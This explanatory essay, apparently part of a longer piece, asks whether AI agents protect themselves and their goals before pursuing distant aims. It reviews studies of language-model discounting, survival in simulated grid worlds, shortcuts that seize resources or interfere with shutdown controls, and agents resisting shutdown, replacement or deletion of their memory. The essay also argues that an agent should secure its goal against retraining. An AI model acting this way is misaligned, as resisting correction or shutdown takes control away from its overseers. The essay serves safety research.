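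An optimiser may also lose its goal through a fault or because somebody retrains it. If the goal yields value only while the agent works on it, losing the goal ends that value just as a meteorite strike would, so the yearly chance of losing it should be added to the hazard rate. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount has a 1% chance each year of losing interest in paperclips. The longest delay it should accept to halve the meteorite hazard then falls from 693,000 years to 1.8 days. The agent should therefore secure its goal before it builds a telescope to guard against meteorites.

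## Agents with limited foresight, and what tests of AI agents show

An agent may care about the year one million as much as about tomorrow and still ignore it, because predicting that far ahead takes more computing power than the agent has. Weak chess programs have this problem. They search only a few moves ahead, then give each position where the search stops a rough score. If a sacrifice loses a bishop now but wins the game twelve moves later, a program that searches eight moves ahead finds only the lost bishop. It will not make the sacrifice, and it will capture pieces that a stronger opponent sacrifices to gain an advantage later.

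The same limit can rule out protection. Suppose an agent doesn't discount, but can predict only a certain number of years ahead and ignores the rest. Its goal pays out steadily, and ten years of protective work would cut its hazard from 1% to 0.1% a year. It will start on its goal at once if it can look 60 years ahead, but will protect first if it can look 70. It would have to look about 6,300 years ahead to first take on a ten-year project that halves the one-in-a-million meteorite hazard. An agent that always looks 60 years ahead will make the same choice every year, because the period it can predict moves forward with it.

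### Discounting or bad estimates

People disagree about whether the chess program discounts the future. Some think it does in practice, because it gives no weight to events beyond its search, and a faster computer makes it play more patiently. Others reply that a win in fifty moves counts as much as a win in five, so the program has no preference for early results and is only bad at estimating. They add that an agent short of computing power doesn't have to ignore everything after some date, because it can use a cruder method that covers the whole future. Defenders of the discounting view answer that a slow computer can't read a game of go 150 moves deep, however much weight it gives the result.

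Both views predict that a short-sighted agent will neglect distant threats, but the estimation view is a better guide to what would change its behaviour. The meteorite problem is much easier than go. If the hazard is constant, a one-line formula gives the value of the next million years. A short-sighted agent that learned the formula would build its telescope, but an agent with a 5% discount rate would still not build one after doing the same calculation.

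A rough score can also lead an agent to take precautions it couldn't have planned. Many chess programs give points for a sheltered king, so they castle long before their search reaches an attack. Similarly, an agent whose score rewards having spare parts might store them without predicting any particular breakdown.

Agents built on language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, can be short-sighted in this way. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes agents that choose whichever next step looks best, and others that simulate a few steps before choosing. Simulation helps only to a limited extent, because early decisions still depend mainly on estimates that stop after a few steps, and the agent can't revise those decisions using what it finds later in the plan. Protecting itself and its target first is an early decision whose benefits come late, so an agent like this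 could easily get it wrong.

### Building impatience in

An old proposal would use real discounting as a safety measure. An AI system with a steep discount rate would have little reason to make long preparations. It would spend what it earned instead of investing it, and people could keep influencing it through trade. In one version, the system would also discount human approval steeply, so that it wouldn't annoy people now to win more approval much later. But it would discount human welfare at the same rate as people do, because if it discounted their welfare faster than they did, it could credibly threaten them with a terrible future.

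A steep discount rate would end most meteorite defence, but it would do much less to discourage protection against threats that are large and quick to remove. Suppose a system has a 39% chance of being switched off within a year, which is a hazard rate of 0.5, and could cut that rate to 0.05. At a discount rate of 5% a year, it should accept a delay of up to three years to do so. At 100% a year, which leaves next year's results with 37% of their value, it should still accept 87 days. For even an hour's precaution not to be worthwhile, designers would have to make results lose about 16% of their value with each day of delay. A result a month away would then count for 0.6% of the same result today, and the system would be useless for most long projects.

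Critics also object that the danger comes more from a system's power than from its patience. A powerful system might soon own everything people could offer it in trade, and would then have no reason to bargain. Impatience can also make a conflict start sooner, as in the earlier example of an AI choosing between attacking now and waiting for a better chance. The critics would rather give the system goals that people share, which would make its discount rate much less important.

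Another objection is that more patient agents would end up shaping the future. If two agents start with equal resources that grow by 5% a year, and one spends its growth while the other reinvests, the patient one owns over 99% of the total after a century. The proposal therefore offers little lasting protection unless nearly everyone who builds powerful AI adopts it, although this doesn't make the impatient agent itself dangerous.

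### How patient language models are

Language models have no explicitly set discount rate, so researchers infer one from their choices. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years, at interest rates from 1% to 20%. If a model's answers are consistent enough, they imply an annual interest rate. But the model is choosing on behalf of a user, so its answers may reflect what it has learned about good financial advice.

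Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, offered 12 models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and told them to be future-oriented or present-oriented. On their scale, these instructions could change a model's discount factor by at most 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented, and grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial.

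In more recent measurements, models appear more patient than people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire whose answers are fitted to a hyperbolic discount curve. They found that the models' discount rates were one-third to one-eighth of those of human participants. A reward loses half its value when delayed by about 77 days at the human rate, and by more than 200 days at the models' rates. The models still discount the future substantially, and nobody knows whether the curve holds for delays of a thousand years.

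The preferences were also unstable. Reasoning step by step made one small model less patient and a larger one more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which used rewards of about $25, $55 and $85, likewise found that most models' choices didn't follow any normal pattern of discounting.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested whether 30 models could reason about a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. With deadlines of one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and two versions of GPT-5.4 were right 95–100% of the time, but the smaller Claude models seemed to use a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

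The same work is relevant to the proposal to build impatience into an AI. By adding a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity, Rios-Sialer and colleagues multiplied the relative odds that it would prefer a long-term answer by about 3.4. They could also shift its preference towards short-term answers. Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse. Designers may therefore be able to adjust a model's patience directly, though a shift in its answers to short questions is weak evidence about what it would do during a long project.

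None of these models had a goal of its own that it could lose by being destroyed. The questionnaires measure something like δ, but they include no hazard that the model could reduce.

### Survival against a task

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents on a simulated 30-by-30 grid where moving used energy and an agent without energy died. In one experiment, they told agents to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed a poison zone that would kill them "soon", GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only 33% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

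Masumori and Ikegami concluded that models had absorbed a survival instinct from human writing. But their result fits instrumental convergence poorly, because an agent that wants only the treasure has no use for a long life without it. The models that always complied made only about half as much progress as on the safe path, which suggests that the poison killed them before they arrived. An agent's refusal to go could therefore mean that it valued its life, or only that it thought the task was hopeless. The reported rates are all multiples of one-sixth, so each model may have had only six trials.

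A small change in wording made a large difference to one model's behaviour. With two starving agents and no food, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in 17% when one added sentence told it that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without that sentence.

Some experiments make survival the goal from the start. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) ran 570 simulations of 13 rounds each. Its default instructions told every agent that its primary goal was to survive by maintaining its power, so any self-protection may simply be obedience. *OpenLife* (2026) gave six agents an energy budget that shrank with every call to the underlying model, and treated running out as death. The agents learned to save, wait and change strategy, but the designers had designed them to persist rather than to complete a task, so they had no separate goal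 to postpone.

Agents in a fishing game in *Theory of Scene* (2026) came closer to protecting a target. They shared a stock of fish for 120 rounds and knew when the game would end. With the paper's coordination method, they took only about as much as the stock could replace, then caught nearly all the remaining fish at the end, when leaving them would have had no value. An optimiser with a known end date should do the same. Agents using two rival methods ran out of fish earlier. However, the successful agents fished throughout, so they protected the stock while pursuing their goal rather than beforehand, and the coordination method may explain their success more than the models' own foresight does.

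### Playing safe when there is time left

In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose gains and losses change their budget, and which must stop when it reaches zero. They proved that, under certain conditions, an agent with a small budget should choose the safest action if it has a long time left and gamble if it has little time. Near the end, it has few future rewards to lose, and it can't lose more than its remaining budget. An agent with a large enough budget should take the action with the highest expected reward.

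In their example, an AI assistant loses its user if the user's satisfaction runs out. Asking for more detail always adds 1 point of satisfaction. A moderate answer adds 7 on average, but has a 10% chance of losing 20. While satisfaction is low and many rounds remain, the assistant should keep asking for detail. Once satisfaction is above 20, it can survive a bad answer and should switch to moderate ones. This is a small-scale case of protecting first, because the assistant gives up most of the early reward for safety, values that safety only for the later rewards it makes possible, and eventually stops being cautious.

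Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a simpler game on five language models. A player starts with $1 and chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a golden coin that wins or loses $10 with equal chances. Going broke ends the game. With three rounds to play, starting with the golden coin gives an expected final total of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, starting with silver is better, at $11 against $10.

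All five models chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold when they could reason at length, and silver when told to reason as little as possible. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason before answering, also chose silver. More foresight made the models less cautious here, because they could see when survival was no longer worth much. Jarne Ornia and colleagues offered this as an illustration, not a statistical result. It is still some of the best evidence that a model can treat survival as a means, although the researchers had told the models to maximise their expected returns.

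### Shortcuts and shutdown

Tests with realistic office tasks show some instrumental reasoning, but only over short periods. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Some shortcuts involved taking resources or interfering with shutdown controls. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases.

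Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Making a permitted shortcut useless cut its use by 7.6 percentage points, but dramatic language about the agent's existence had almost no effect. This pattern fits agents that do what helps with the task better than agents with a general fear of ending. But in 74 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed as shortcuts taken for the task's sake, the agent had tried the official route first. In those cases the agent reacted to an obstacle when it met it, whereas protecting first means dealing with obstacles in advance.

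*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of how agents respond to decisions about themselves, such as shutdown or replacement, found more resistance. It ran 15 models through 142 scenarios and found some form of self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In runs with self-preservation, agents mentioned their own fate 37% of the time, the task 30% and other people 19%.

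Agents' stated reasons can be misleading, but these two kinds of case also responded to different changes. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, cases in which they mentioned their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of runs, while those in which they mentioned the task stayed at 12%. In another comparison, a coding agent that had to remove itself and its memory resisted in 10% of runs, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The agent seems to have been protecting something other than itself in that case, as the argument about targets would predict, but it could equally have learned from its training that people shouldn't delete medical notes.

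### The missing test

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for self-preservation in AI systems available up to mid-2025 as "weakly plausible". They based this on two studies of sudden crises. Neither study tested "long-horizon preventive action", and the newer experiments don't test it either.

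| Experiment | How far ahead the goal lay | Whether protection delayed it |
|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami, treasure task | 20 steps | No protective step available |
| *Survival at Any Cost?* | 13 rounds | Survival was the goal |
| *OpenLife* | No fixed end | Persistence was the goal |
| *Theory of Scene*, fishing game | 120 rounds | Smaller catches, but no pause in fishing |
| Jarne Ornia and colleagues, coin game | 3 or 10 rounds | The safe coin also earned money |
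| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | One short task | Shortcuts helped to finish the task |
| Zhang and colleagues | At most 20 turns | No long protective step before the work |

No study covered here directly tests whether an agent with a distant goal would protect itself and its target first. A game could test this. The agent would run a factory that makes one paperclip a turn, and each turn there would be a 1% chance that a meteorite destroys the factory. The agent could stop production for 20 turns to build a shield that cuts the chance to 0.1%. In a game of 1,000 turns, building the shield first raises the expected output from about 100 paperclips to about 510. In a game of 50 turns, it lowers the expected output from about 39 to about 24. An agent that protects itself only as a means to making paperclips should therefore build the shield in the long game but not in the short one.

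The instructions should describe the factory and the scoring without telling the agent to survive. The meteorite should threaten only the agent in some games and only its stock of paperclips in others. Other games should have an identical agent ready to take over, or a shield that does nothing. An agent that builds the useless shield as often as the working one is probably following a habit. Researchers could also let the agent build the shield on any turn, to see whether it does so at the start or halfway through.

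If the agent never builds the shield, the researchers could tell it the expected output of each plan and let it play again. If it then builds the shield first, poor foresight was the problem. If it still starts making paperclips at once, it may be discounting the future, or it may not be trying to maximise the score.
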